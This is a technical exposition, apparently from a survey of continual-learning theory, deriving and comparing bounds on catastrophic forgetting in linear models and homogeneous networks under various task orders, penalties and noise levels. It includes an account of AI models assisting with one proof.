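Adding weights could reduce forgetting in a more useful way if the model still learned the first task well. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) proves a result of this kind for data in which each example has a small number h of hidden factors and its label is an exact linear function of them. The model sees d features, which are mixtures of the hidden factors plus noise, and has one weight per feature.

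The second task has the same labels as the first, but a random orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its inputs without changing their lengths. Goldfarb and Hand chose this set-up as a tractable version of a common benchmark in which each new task shuffles the pixels of the same images.

Their theorem requires at least as many examples as hidden factors and at least 17 times as many weights as examples. With high probability, the second task then raises the expected squared error on the first by at most

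(66 √(n/d) + 12/(dγ)) × E₀

where E₀ is the error of a model that always predicts zero, and γ is the strength of the hidden factors relative to the noise in the features. The γ term is small unless the signal is very weak, and the theorem also requires d to be at least 1/γ.

In a space with many dimensions, a randomly rotated row space is almost perpendicular to the original one, with all principal angles between them close to 90°. Training on task 2 therefore barely changes the predictions for task 1.

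The constants in the bound are so large that it is smaller than E₀ only when d is more than 4,356 times n, and it guarantees a rise of less than 10% of E₀ only when d is more than about 435,000 times n. In practice, forgetting seems to shrink at much smaller ratios of d to n. Goldfarb and Hand simulated the model with 20 hidden factors, 100 examples and up to 2,000 weights. The gap between the errors before and after task 2 narrowed as the number of weights grew, and the model's error stayed below that of always predicting zero.

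The theorem bounds only the increase in error, so it would also hold for a model that never learned task 1. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, closed this gap. With at least 20 times as many weights as examples and a signal that is not too weak, the error on task 1 is, with high probability, at most

- (72 √(h/n) + 18 n/d) × E₀ after task 1
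- (72 √(h/n) + 96 √(n/d)) × E₀ after task 2

Both bounds are small if the hidden factors are far fewer than the examples and the examples far fewer than the weights. The first term does not shrink as the model grows, because it depends on how well the h factors can be estimated from n examples. It is below 1 only when there are more than 5,184 examples per hidden factor. But forgetting as a share of what the model first learned goes to zero as d grows. This is the important difference from the Gaussian model of Lin and colleagues, where the learning vanishes too.

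### When more weights do not help

In both of these theorems, the second task transforms the whole input space. Goldfarb and colleagues studied a random transformation that acts only on a randomly chosen subspace, which makes up a fraction α of the d dimensions. The tasks are identical when α is 0, and the whole space rotates when α is 1. Both tasks have the same labels, training starts with all weights at zero, and the first task can use any data that a linear model fits exactly.

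Their theorem gives the expected loss on task 1 for the worst possible data, as a function of α and the fraction of the d dimensions that task 1's row space fills. The table gives values of this formula for large d, scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1 on the worst-case data.

| Fraction of the space transformed, α | Row space fills 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
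| 25% | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.273 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.535 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.119 | 0.875 | 2.00 |

In the most overparameterised column, forgetting is worst when the transformation affects half of the space. In the other columns, it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. Going from 10% to 1% greatly reduces forgetting if the whole space rotates, but makes no visible difference if half of it rotates.

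The one-example formula explains the 1% column. In a very large space, the transformed part of an input ends up almost perpendicular to where it was, while the untouched part stays in place. The cosine of the angle between the old and new inputs is therefore about 1 − α. The labels are the same, so for a label of 1 the residual is 1 − (1 − α) = α, and the loss on task 1 is

α²(1 − α)²

This is also the limit of the theorem as the number of weights grows. It peaks at 1/16 when α = ½. The inputs are then 60° apart, rather than 45°, because the labels stay fixed here instead of the length of w*. Extra weights don't change the angle between the inputs, so they cannot remove the forgetting.

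The values in the last column have a different cause. If the data fill all d dimensions, each task has exactly one solution, and training on task 2 moves the weights all the way to the transformed copy of w₁. The squared distance between w₁ and its copy is on average 2α times the squared length of w₁. In general, no weights fit both tasks, so this column is outside the jointly realisable case.

Tasks that are completely dissimilar in this sense need not have perpendicular inputs. With one example per task and only two weights, a completely random rotation leaves the inputs at 45° on average, which is the worst angle when the tasks share a solution. With thousands of weights, the same random rotation puts them close to 90°. Goldfarb and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with the 45° theorem, which concerns a fixed pair of tasks, whereas their results average over random second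 tasks.

They also simulated average-case data using Goldfarb and Hand's hidden-factor model with 500, 1,000 and 3,000 weights, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 3,000 weights, the error on task 1 was highest at intermediate task similarity. With 500 weights, it was highest for the least similar tasks.

Goldfarb and colleagues caution that adding weights to a linear model differs from widening a neural network. In the linear model, the number of weights directly controls how much the tasks' row spaces overlap. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* cites Goldfarb and Hand among studies in which width reduces forgetting, often because the weights of a wide network stay close to their starting values. Goldfarb and Hand's linear theorems depend on the second task's inputs being nearly perpendicular to the first task's, not on the weights staying close to their starting values.

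## Does forgetting fade over a long sequence of tasks?

Forgetting fades when tasks repeat in a cycle or arrive in random order. When each task comes only once and the order is unfavourable, the model can forget almost everything it learned. Like the two-task analysis, these results assume that the tasks are jointly realisable and that training on each one continues until the fit is exact.

### A product of projections

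Fitting task t applies the projection Pₜ to the current error in the weights, so k rounds of training apply k projections in a row:

wₖ − w* = Pₖ ⋯ P₂P₁(w₀ − w*)

Evron and colleagues built their 2022 analysis on this formula. It holds for every weight vector w* that fits all the tasks, so the weights never move away from any joint solution. Pythagoras' theorem also says how much closer they come in each round:

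‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²

As with single SGD steps, the squared distance to w* can fall by at most its initial value, ‖w₀ − w*‖², so the moves must eventually become small. A small move means that the weights already almost fitted the task that arrived. If every task keeps returning, the model must end up almost fitting all of them.

Every update lies in the row space of some task's data, so the argument for a single task also applies to all the tasks' data stacked together. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) states that in regression, if the weights converge to a joint solution, it must therefore be the one nearest w₀. Israel Halperin proved in 1962 that projections repeated in a cycle do converge.

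Cycling through the tasks indefinitely therefore converges to the same weights as a single run on the pooled data. The earlier Kaczmarz example is a case of this, with each equation as a task.

### Little forgetting, but far from the joint solution

Convergence to that point can be extremely slow. Suppose two tasks have one input each, of length 1, at an angle θ, and the model alternates between them. After the first round the error has some length g, and each later round multiplies it by cos θ. After k rounds the squared distance to the joint solution is

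g² (cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹

and, if task 2 came last, the loss on task 1 is this number times sin²θ.

With θ = 1°, 97% of the squared distance remains after 100 rounds, but the loss on task 1 is only 0.0003 g² because the remaining error lies in a direction that barely affects either task's predictions. A small angle makes the distance shrink slowly, but it also means that the distance has little effect on the loss.

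A guarantee that holds for all pairs of tasks is therefore possible for forgetting but not for the distance. The next table gives the angle that causes the most forgetting after k rounds for g = 1, where forgetting is again half the loss on task 1.

| Rounds k | Most harmful angle | Forgetting at that angle | Squared distance still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 18° | 0.019 | 0.39 |
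| 100 | 5.7° | 0.0018 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.8° | 0.00018 | 0.37 |

Worst-case forgetting falls like 1/(2ek), where e ≈ 2.718. The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting also moves from 45° toward zero. After many passes, nearly identical tasks cause the most forgetting because each corrects so little of the error the other leaves.

### One pass in the worst order

Suppose a model with two weights starts at (0, 0), and the labels come from w* = (1, 0). The first task has input (0, 1) and label 0. Each later task turns the input by another 1°, until the 91st task has input (1, 0) and label 1. Training on each later task turns the error, w − w*, by 1° and shortens it by only 0.015%. After 91 tasks, the error has turned by 90° and still has 98.6% of its original length.

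The weights are now (1, 0.986). The model fits the last task perfectly, but it predicts 0.986 instead of 0 for the first task, a loss of 0.97. The average loss over all 91 tasks is 0.49. The model fit each task exactly when it trained on that task, but it made almost no progress toward w*.

Evron and colleagues make this worse by placing most of the tasks close to the first one. The final error is then nearly perpendicular to most solution lines, which raises the loss on almost every task. They scale the problem so that the loss on a task cannot exceed 1. As the sequence gets longer, forgetting approaches 1, and the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. They call a task order catastrophic if its worst-case forgetting does not go to zero.

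The construction depends on the small steps between neighbouring tasks. A single 45° jump anywhere in the 91-task sequence would have halved the squared error.

### Tasks in a fixed cycle

A repeating cycle prevents this outcome, although it may take a long time. With M tasks, three or more, Evron and colleagues proved that the worst-case forgetting after k rounds lies between

M²/(24ek) and the smaller of M²/√k and M²(d − r)/(2k)

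where r is the largest row-space dimension among the tasks. The result applies once the model has been through more than M cycles.

The proof of the upper bounds starts from the fact that the squared distance shrinks. If a whole cycle barely reduces the distance, each round's move was short. But by the time task m arrives, the weights have made m − 1 other moves, which can add up. So the loss on task m at the start of the cycle can be up to m times the decrease in squared distance over the whole cycle. This factor of m is one reason the bounds depend on M.

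For ten tasks and 100,000 rounds, the lower bound is 0.000015 and the upper bound M²/√k is 0.32, so the 2022 theory left a wide gap. According to Evron and colleagues' 2025 paper, Kong and colleagues later improved the upper bound to the order of M³/k, which would be about 0.01 here, ignoring constants. If the sequence runs back and forth, so that its second half mirrors its first, the worst case is of order M²/k, the same order as the lower bound. In 2026, Yu and Diakonikolas obtained tight bounds for the cyclic Kaczmarz method, according to Schliserman and Koren.

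### Random order, and why the last round is hard to bound

The dependence on M disappears when each round picks one of the tasks with equal probability, so that tasks can repeat. Here the loss on a task is the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest weights that solve the task perfectly. The ordinary squared loss is no larger than this if no singular value of the data exceeds 1.

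This squared distance is also the squared length of the model's move if it trains on the task next. The expected squared move in the next round therefore equals the current loss averaged over all M tasks. Since the squared moves add up to at most ‖w₀ − w*‖², the average loss over k rounds is at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/k. The weights from a randomly chosen round meet this bound in expectation, and so does the average of the weights over the k rounds.

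A learner normally keeps its latest weights, though, and these can be worse than the weights from a typical round. Suppose the solution lines of two tasks lie 10° on either side of the initial error. After one round of training, the average loss rises from 0.030 to 0.057 times the initial squared distance, because the model now fits one task and its error is 20° from the other task's solution line.

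In 2022, Evron and colleagues proved the first guarantee for the latest weights, a bound of 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights, r is the average row-space dimension of the tasks and k is the number of rounds. For a model with a million weights and tasks of 1,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 only after about nine million rounds. The bound grows with model size, but it remained unclear whether forgetting does too.

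Evron and colleagues answered in 2025 that it need not, by treating a whole task as one step of SGD. The step has a learning rate of 1, and the loss for task m is

fₘ(w) = ½‖Xₘ⁺(Xₘw − yₘ)‖²

which is half the squared distance to the task's nearest perfect solution. Its gradient is the bracketed vector, so subtracting the gradient once gives the nearest-solution formula. Any theorem about the last step of SGD then becomes a theorem about forgetting. Existing theorems mostly required smaller learning rates, so they proved new ones.

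Their bound, k^(−1/4), does not depend on the number of weights or tasks. Attia, Schliserman, Sherman and Koren improved it to k^(−1/2) later that year and asked whether their rate was the best possible. Dereziński and Dong (2026) showed in April, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, that it was not, and two months later they improved the bound to 1/k.

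| Result | Guarantee | Value at k = 10,000, without constants | Extra rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | k^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 16 times as many |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | k^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 4 times as many |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | k^(−3/4) | 0.001 | 2.5 times as many |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | 1/k | 0.0001 | twice as many |

The bound can improve further only by a constant factor, because forgetting on the worst pair of tasks already falls at a rate of 1/k. All four results describe the same training procedure, so the improved bounds reflect better proofs rather than less forgetting.

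### The proof of the 1/k bound

Let D(T) be the expected squared distance to w* after T rounds. The average loss after T rounds equals the expected decrease in the next round, D(T) − D(T+1). These decreases add up to at most D(0), so if they never grew, the decrease after T rounds would be at most D(0)/(T+1). They can grow, as the 10° example shows, but Dereziński and Dong published a proof that the bound still holds up to a factor of 3.

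The proof begins by drawing T + 1 tasks at random and comparing two runs. One trains on all of them, and the other skips the task in round t. The T tasks that remain are still independent random draws, so the second run ends, on average, at squared distance D(T), whichever round it skipped. Averaging over all the rounds that could be skipped gives the leave-one-out identity:

D(T) − D(T+1) = (1/(T+1)) × the expected total, over all t, of the extra squared distance caused by skipping round t

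It remains to show that this total is never more than 3‖w₀ − w*‖², for any list of tasks. Write e for the initial error w₀ − w*, W for the product of all T + 1 projections, and Aₜ for the same product with Pₜ replaced by I − Pₜ. Skipping round t changes the final error from We to We + Aₜe, and the extra squared distance is

2(We)·(Aₜe) + ‖Aₜe‖²

Applying the later projections to the full run's move in round t gives the vector Aₜe. Projections cannot lengthen a vector, so the terms ‖Aₜe‖² add up to at most the sum of the squared lengths of the moves, which is at most ‖e‖².

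Bounding the other part requires a bound on the sum of all the matrices Aₜ. The proof replaces each projection Pₜ in the product W with Pₜ + z(I − Pₜ), where z is a complex number. The derivative of this product at z = 0 is the sum of the Aₜ. When z has absolute value 1, each factor preserves lengths, so the product has norm 1. By Cauchy's estimate from complex analysis, the norm of the derivative at z = 0 is then at most 1. This part contributes at most 2‖e‖², and the total is at most 3‖e‖².

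The average loss after T rounds is thus at most 3‖w₀ − w*‖²/(T+1). After 299 rounds it is at most 1% of the initial squared distance, regardless of the number of tasks or weights. The same theorem settles a question about SGD on noiseless regression that Berthier, Bach and Gaillard raised in 2020.

AI models found this proof. For the April result, Dereziński and Dong reduced the problem by hand to an elementary inequality, and ChatGPT Pro then proved it with the exponent 3/4. That approach could not improve the exponent beyond about 0.753 because of the reduction done by hand, so they next gave the models the whole problem.

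ChatGPT Pro 5.5 worked for 93 minutes and answered that the question was open. Gemini Deep Think 3.1 took several hours and answered that the 1/k bound was true, but it gave no valid proof and cited a theorem that does not exist in the paper it named. But its answer contained the useful idea of writing the loss as the difference between applying an averaging operation T times and T + 1 times, and it connected such differences to a branch of functional analysis that Dereziński and Dong did not know.

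They summarised Gemini's idea in a short document and gave it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT found numerical support for the bound but reported that the bound did not follow from Gemini's references. After further prompting, it produced its own proof. Dereziński and Dong checked the proof and rewrote it for clarity. They think human researchers would very likely have solved the problem with enough time.

### From the average loss to forgetting

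The 3/(T+1) bound concerns a task drawn afresh, whereas forgetting concerns the tasks that shaped the current weights. In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren published a bound for forgetting itself. If each task's loss is half the squared distance to its nearest perfect solution, the expected forgetting after k random tasks is at most

10‖w₀ − w*‖²/k

That loss cannot exceed half the initial squared distance, so the bound becomes informative only after 20 tasks. Their argument for going from fresh tasks to seen ones also works with Dereziński and Dong's smaller constant, which reduces the 10 to 4.

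Both papers compare a full run with a run that omits one round. Schliserman and Koren replace the complex analysis with standard tools of convex optimisation, and they allow any fixed step less than twice the length of an exact fit. Dereziński and Dong allow steps only up to the length of an exact fit.

By these bounds, a fixed cycle can also cause more forgetting than random order. With 128 tasks and an initial distance of 1, the worst cycle causes forgetting of at least 251/k in the ordinary squared loss, while random order causes at most 20/k by Schliserman and Koren's bound. Evron and colleagues had seen less forgetting with random order than with the cycle in a simulation with 128 one-example tasks and two weights.

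The 1/k theorems assume that tasks are drawn independently, so tasks can repeat. Random order also limits forgetting when no task repeats. Evron and colleagues proved a bound of M^(−1/4) in 2025 for a single shuffled pass through M tasks, and *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* reports an improvement to M^(−1/2). The catastrophic forgetting in the 91-task sequence is therefore due to its order, not to the lack of repetition.

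### Choosing the most different task next

If random jumps help, deliberately large ones might help more. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* studies two rules for choosing the next task. The maximum-distance rule picks the task that would move the weights the farthest, which by Pythagoras' theorem brings them as close as possible to w* in that round. The maximum-residual rule picks the task with the highest current loss, which is easier to compute than the distance. In the 91-task example, the maximum-distance rule would start with the last task and reach w* in one round.

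In an earlier study, Bell and Lawrence expected that placing similar tasks next to each other would work best, but found the opposite. In line with that finding, the average loss fell faster under the greedy rules than under random order, both on Gaussian regression data and on a sequence of two-class image tasks made from CIFAR-100. The image experiment trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, with a penalty on movement from the previous weights. The maximum-residual rule did about as well as the maximum-distance rule, even when it estimated each task's loss from 1% of the data.

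The guarantees for greedy selection are weaker than the experiments suggest. If each task can appear only once, greedy selection leaves a loss on some collections of tasks that does not vanish, however many tasks there are. If tasks can repeat, the bound is k^(−1/3), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/k bound now known for random order. Both rates are upper bounds, so they do not show that greedy selection is slower. A mixture of greedy and random choices keeps the guarantees of random order and did well in the experiments.

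A greedy rule needs some access to all the remaining tasks to choose the next one. It therefore suits a laboratory that can schedule its own training data, but not a learner that must train on tasks in the order they arrive.

### Classification tasks

As the single-task theory of the max-margin solution explains, a classifier that separates its training data has no finite best weights, so "train until the fit is exact" needs a different meaning. Evron and colleagues (2023) add a penalty (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖² to the exponential loss and let λ go to zero. The weights then grow like ln(1/λ), but their direction approaches that of weights updated by projection. For each task, the projection moves the weights to the nearest point where the label times the output is at least 1 for every training example.

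Unlike in regression, the constraints here are inequalities. Take two tasks whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with a positive label. The first task moves the weights from zero to (1, 0). The output for the second input is then 0.6, so the second task moves the weights to (1.24, 0.32).

With regression labels of 1, this move would cause an error on the first task, and further rounds would bring the weights to (1, 0.5). With classification, the first constraint still holds because 1.24 is more than 1, so the weights stay at (1.24, 0.32) in all later rounds. The shortest weights that satisfy both tasks are again (1, 0.5), and they give the joint max-margin direction. The weights reached by training also satisfy both tasks, but their margin is 0.78 per unit of weight length, compared with 0.89 for the shortest weights. In general, a joint solution reached in this way can be up to twice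 as long as the shortest.

Much else carries over from regression. The weights never move away from the set of joint solutions, and an adversarial single pass can leave them far from it. Evron and colleagues also proved that if the tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the distance to that set shrinks exponentially, though the speed depends on the data. Schliserman and Koren give a bound that does not, for tasks drawn at random:

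129‖w₀ − w*‖² log²(ek)/k

Here log is the natural logarithm. Because of the large constant, this bound becomes informative only after about 34,000 tasks. The paper leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary for losses other than the squared loss.

### Classification with a fixed number of steps

The projection picture depends on minimising the penalised loss fully, and practitioners more often train for a set number of steps. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* analyses gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss with K steps per task and no penalty. If one weight vector can separate all the tasks and they come in a cycle, then from any starting weights

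w = ŵ ln t + a bounded remainder

where t is the number of tasks trained so far, counting repeats, and ŵ is the joint max-margin solution. With random order the direction still converges to that of ŵ, with probability 1. In the two-task example, the weights would now approach the direction of (1, 0.5), not that of (1.24, 0.32).

Training on a single task pulls the weights toward that task's max-margin direction, and the max-margin direction for all the tasks together need not be a combination of the individual ones. Training on the tasks in sequence reaches this joint direction because each visit is too short for any one task to dominate. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the examples with the smallest margins across all the tasks, as it would in a single run on the pooled data.

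The theorem requires the learning rate to be below a small limit that is inversely proportional to K, the number of steps per task. In the two-task example, the learning rate times K must stay below about 0.26, so a learning rate of 0.1 allows only two steps per task. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

After J cycles, the total loss is at most of order ln²J/J, and the average forgetting within a cycle is at most of order ln⁴J/J². Forgetting fades faster than the loss because later cycles change the weights less and less. If no weight vector separates all the tasks, the joint loss has a unique minimum, and cyclic training with small enough steps converges to it.

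### Homogeneous deep networks

In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. This is true of networks that have no bias terms and use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* that training homogeneous networks with a vanishing penalty is again a sequence of projections onto each task's margin constraints.

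But the sets that satisfy those constraints are no longer convex, so a straight line between two solutions can leave the set. The nearest solution may not be unique, and a projection can move the weights away from the joint solutions. Repetition therefore no longer guarantees that forgetting fades.

Their counterexample has two tasks and four trainable weights. The model is a network with squared weights, like the diagonal networks described earlier, so its two coefficients are β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂². Each task has one example with a positive label, and the two inputs are about (0.11, 1) and (0.11, −1). A joint solution needs a β₁ of about 9.

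Changing β₂ fits either task alone with a much smaller weight change, because the second input is nine times larger. Training therefore makes β₂ positive for the first task and negative for the second, while u₁ and v₁ stay at zero. After every round the model misclassifies one of the two examples. This failure occurs with any task order and on a range of similar datasets.

An ordinary linear model would solve the same two tasks, because each projection moves its first weight a little and its distance to the joint solution (9, 0) shrinks by 2.4% per round. In the squared model, the first coefficient, β₁, can grow only if u₁ does, and a small change in u₁ from zero has almost no effect on β₁. The theorem concerns the exact minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find.

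Schliserman and colleagues show that if a network's output varies smoothly with its weights and training starts close enough to a joint solution, the distance to the set of joint solutions shrinks exponentially under both cyclic and random task orders. They suggest that this may describe the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often do fairly well on a new task before any training on it. The required closeness depends on the network's smoothness, and the theorem does not establish that real pretrained models meet these conditions.

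The speed depends on the ratio r/G, where r is the power in the definition of homogeneity and G measures how sharply the output can respond to a change in the weights. Each added layer raises r by one, but G typically grows exponentially with depth. The guarantee therefore gets weaker for deeper networks, which fits Guha and Lakshman's experimental finding that deeper networks forget more.

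## Does moving less on each task reduce forgetting?

A model whose weights move less on each new task forgets less, but it also learns less. For jointly realisable tasks in random order, the best guarantees for limited movement are no longer better than those for fitting each task exactly. Limited movement does help when labels are noisy or tasks have different teachers, because fitting the latest task exactly then also fits its errors and peculiarities.

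### A penalty and a step budget

There are two common ways to limit movement. The first adds a penalty to the loss, so that the weights after task t minimise

½‖Xₜw − yₜ‖² + (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

The second is a step budget. The learner starts at wₜ₋₁, takes N gradient steps on the plain loss, and moves on to the next task even if the model does not yet fit the current one.

As on a single task, the penalty closes a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the gap to the nearest exact fit along a direction with singular value σ, and a budget of N steps closes a fraction 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᴺ. The step budget takes less computation, because the penalty method has to minimise the penalised loss in full on every task.

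The penalty pulls the weights toward those from the previous task, wₜ₋₁. If it pulled toward the starting weights w₀ on every task, the minimum of the penalised loss would depend only on w₀ and the current data, and the model would lose everything it had learned from earlier tasks. Updating the reference point after each task slows the weights down without limiting how far they eventually move. Suppose a model starts at zero and trains repeatedly on one example with input (1, 0) and label 1, using λ = 1. Its first weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1.

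The earlier pair of tasks illustrates the trade-off. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the labels are 1 and 1.4, and both tasks share the solution w* = (1, 1). The model fits the first task exactly and then trains on the second with a penalty.

| λ on task 2 | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Sum | Squared distance to w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
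| 1 | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.218 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.410 | 0.419 | 0.77 |

A moderate penalty gives the lowest total loss on the two tasks. But the exact fit ends closest to w*, so moving less has a drawback if more tasks from the same teacher are likely to follow.

### A whole task as one gradient step

The 2025 analysis by Evron and colleagues treated an exact fit to a task as one step of SGD. Levinstein and colleagues extended this to limited training. Under either scheme, the change in the weights is a linear function of the gap between the current weights and the exact fit. The change is therefore the gradient of a quadratic function, and training on the whole task equals one gradient step on that function. With a step size of 1, the function is

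½ × the sum, over directions, of (fraction closed) × (distance to the exact fit)²

In a direction with singular value σ, half the squared loss is (σ² + λ) times this surrogate loss, so the real loss always lies between λ times and (R² + λ) times the surrogate, where R is the largest singular value in any task's data. A stronger penalty also makes the surrogate flatter, which matters because the theorems then available for the last step of SGD gave better rates on flatter functions.

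For k jointly realisable tasks in random order, Levinstein and colleagues set λ = R²(ln k − 1) on every task. The expected loss, averaged over all M tasks with a factor of ½, is then at most

5R²‖w₀ − w*‖² ln k / k

With this λ, training closes at most 1/ln k of the gap in any direction, or 14% for a sequence of 1,000 tasks. About 16 steps of gradient descent close the same share if ηR² = 0.01.

A penalty that grows along the sequence removes the logarithm from the bound, which becomes 20R²‖w₀ − w*‖²/(k + 1). Over 1,000 tasks, the largest share of the gap that training closes falls from 19% on the first task to 0.05% on the last. With a step budget instead of a penalty and ηR² = 0.01, the schedule would require 23 steps on the first task and less than one step on roughly the last 40, so the learning rate must also fall. No method can guarantee a rate better than 1/k, because a random sequence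 can leave some tasks unseen.

The bounds for exact fitting were much weaker at the time, so Levinstein and colleagues asked whether the better rates required regularisation or whether it only made the proof easier. The later 1/k theorem for exact fitting shows that regularisation isn't required when tasks come in random order. In the same units, the theorem bounds the loss by 1.5R²‖w₀ − w*‖²/(k + 1), with a constant of 1.5 rather than 20.

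The theorem of Dereziński and Dong also covers any fixed penalty, because each round then multiplies the error by a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. It gives

1.5(R² + λ)‖w₀ − w*‖²/(k + 1)

which is smallest at λ = 0. Upper bounds can't prove that exact fitting does better, but the worst-case rate no longer gives a reason to move less.

A fixed cycle of tasks is an exception. Exact fitting can leave a loss of order M²/k in this case, but Levinstein and colleagues cite a result by Cai and Diakonikolas in which a penalty proportional to M√ln(k/M) keeps the loss to order M√ln(k/M)/k. This is a large improvement when the cycle has many tasks, though the guarantee only becomes meaningful after several cycles.

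### Two tasks with noisy labels

Noise gives a stronger reason to limit movement. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) studies two tasks with the same true weight vector but independent label noise. Both tasks' inputs vary along the same perpendicular directions, although by different amounts. This rules out the interference from intermediate angles that causes forgetting in noiseless data, so all the forgetting comes from noise.

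The total excess error can be split into forgetting and intransigence. Intransigence is how far the error on each task, measured just after training on it, exceeds the lowest possible error. A stronger penalty lowers forgetting and raises intransigence.

In one example, the inputs of task 1 have variance 1 along some direction, while those of task 2 have variance 1/n, where n is the number of examples per task. Fitting task 2 exactly then sets the weight in that direction using labels that contain almost no information about it. If the label noise has variance 1, the resulting error in the weight also has variance 1. The error on task 1 is therefore about 1, regardless of n.

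If we now add a penalty of strength n^(−2/3) to the average loss per example, the strength is 0.01 when n = 1,000. Training then closes only 1/11 of the gap in that direction, which leaves an error of about 0.009 on task 1. The penalty also slows learning in a second direction, which only task 2 covers. Training closes half the gap there, but the inputs vary so little along this direction that the remaining gap adds only 0.0025 to the error on task 2.

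A uniform penalty can't always find such a compromise. In another example, the inputs of task 2 have variance 1/n along two directions. Task 1 has already estimated the weight in the first direction well, and its predictions depend on that weight. It has estimated the weight in the second direction badly, and task 2 needs to correct it. The penalty closes the same share f of the gap in both directions, so the excess error is about

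f² + (1 − f)²

This is at least ½ at any penalty strength and with any number of examples. Li and colleagues conjecture that a penalty whose strength varies by direction would solve the problem.

They also simulated pairs of tasks with 200 weights. For moderately dissimilar tasks, error fell about as fast with a tuned penalty as with joint training on both datasets as the number of examples grew, while exact fitting did much worse. For very dissimilar tasks, the tuned penalty also did worse than joint training.

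### The noise floor over many tasks

In a long sequence, fitting each task exactly keeps adding error from noise. In the Gaussian model from before, with 20 examples per task, 100 weights and noise of variance s², each task adds a noise error of about 0.25s² and keeps 80% of the error that earlier tasks left. The total settles at about 0.25s²/(1 − 0.8), or 1.25s², which is five times the noise error after one task.

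*Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the expected error after any number of tasks. The formula assumes inputs with independent entries and holds in the limit of many examples and many weights. The table shows its values for one example per five weights, noise of variance 1, and a single teacher of length 1. Training starts with all weights at zero, so an untrained model has an error of 1.

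| Tasks k | Exact fit | Penalty tuned for 10 tasks | Best penalty for k tasks | Best λ, divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.073 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.0097 | 59 |

Exact fitting does worse than never training at all. A fixed penalty also reaches a floor, and only a stronger penalty lowers it.

A short calculation explains how the best penalty grows. Let u be the average share of the gap that training closes on each task, and let g be the initial distance from the true weights. If u is small, the error after k tasks is approximately

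g² exp(−2uk) + u · ds²/(2n)

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is the noise floor. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = ln(4nkg²/(ds²)) / (2k)

For inputs of variance 1, a strong penalty closes about n/λ of the gap on each task, so the best λ grows like k/ln k, where k is the number of tasks. Karpel and colleagues proved this and showed that the best λ goes to zero when there is no noise and only one teacher. For the worst case without noise, Levinstein and colleagues chose a λ that grows only like ln k. Their penalty limits interference between arbitrary input directions, whereas the k/ln k penalty averages out noise.

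### Teachers that differ from task to task

Karpel and colleagues' formula also allows a different teacher for each task. If the teachers are independent draws around a mean, their spread has much the same effect as label noise. For inputs of variance 1, it replaces s² in the formula for u with

s² + (1 + n/d) × (total variance of the teachers)

With any fixed penalty, the average error over the tasks seen so far eventually rises as more tasks arrive. If the number of tasks goes to infinity first and the penalty second, the weights converge to the mean teacher. Each task then has an error equal to its own teacher's squared distance from the mean, which no single weight vector could avoid on all tasks at once. The final weights lean toward the latest teacher, so according to the formula, a sequence should end with the most typical task.

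They tested the scaling on 500 MNIST images, with the digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other. Every task used the same images, but each training label had a 20% chance of flipping, and in some runs the teacher also varied between tasks. The best penalty grew roughly like k/ln k for both a linear model and a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units. Its value did not match the formula, largely because the pixels were correlated. After preprocessing removed these correlations, the theory matched the experiment.

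### The same rule for a step budget

Karpel and Soudry derived the corresponding result for step budgets. In their model, each task has its own teacher and noisy labels, and the inputs have independent entries. The learner takes N gradient steps per task on half the average squared loss, with the same learning rate η throughout. With inputs of variance 1, a small learning rate closes a share of about Nη on each task. If the teachers are independent draws around a mean that differs from the starting weights, the best learning rate for a long sequence is approximately

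η = (ln k + ln Γ) / (2Nk), where Γ = 4(n/d)g² / (s² + (1 + n/d) × total variance of the teachers)

This is the earlier formula for u with u = Nη, and g now measures the distance from the start to the mean teacher. To leading order, only the product Nη matters. The best learning rate is of order ln k/(Nk), so it halves when the number of steps per task doubles.

A learner can use this to avoid tuning on a long sequence, which would be expensive. It finds the best learning rate for 10 tasks and multiplies it by

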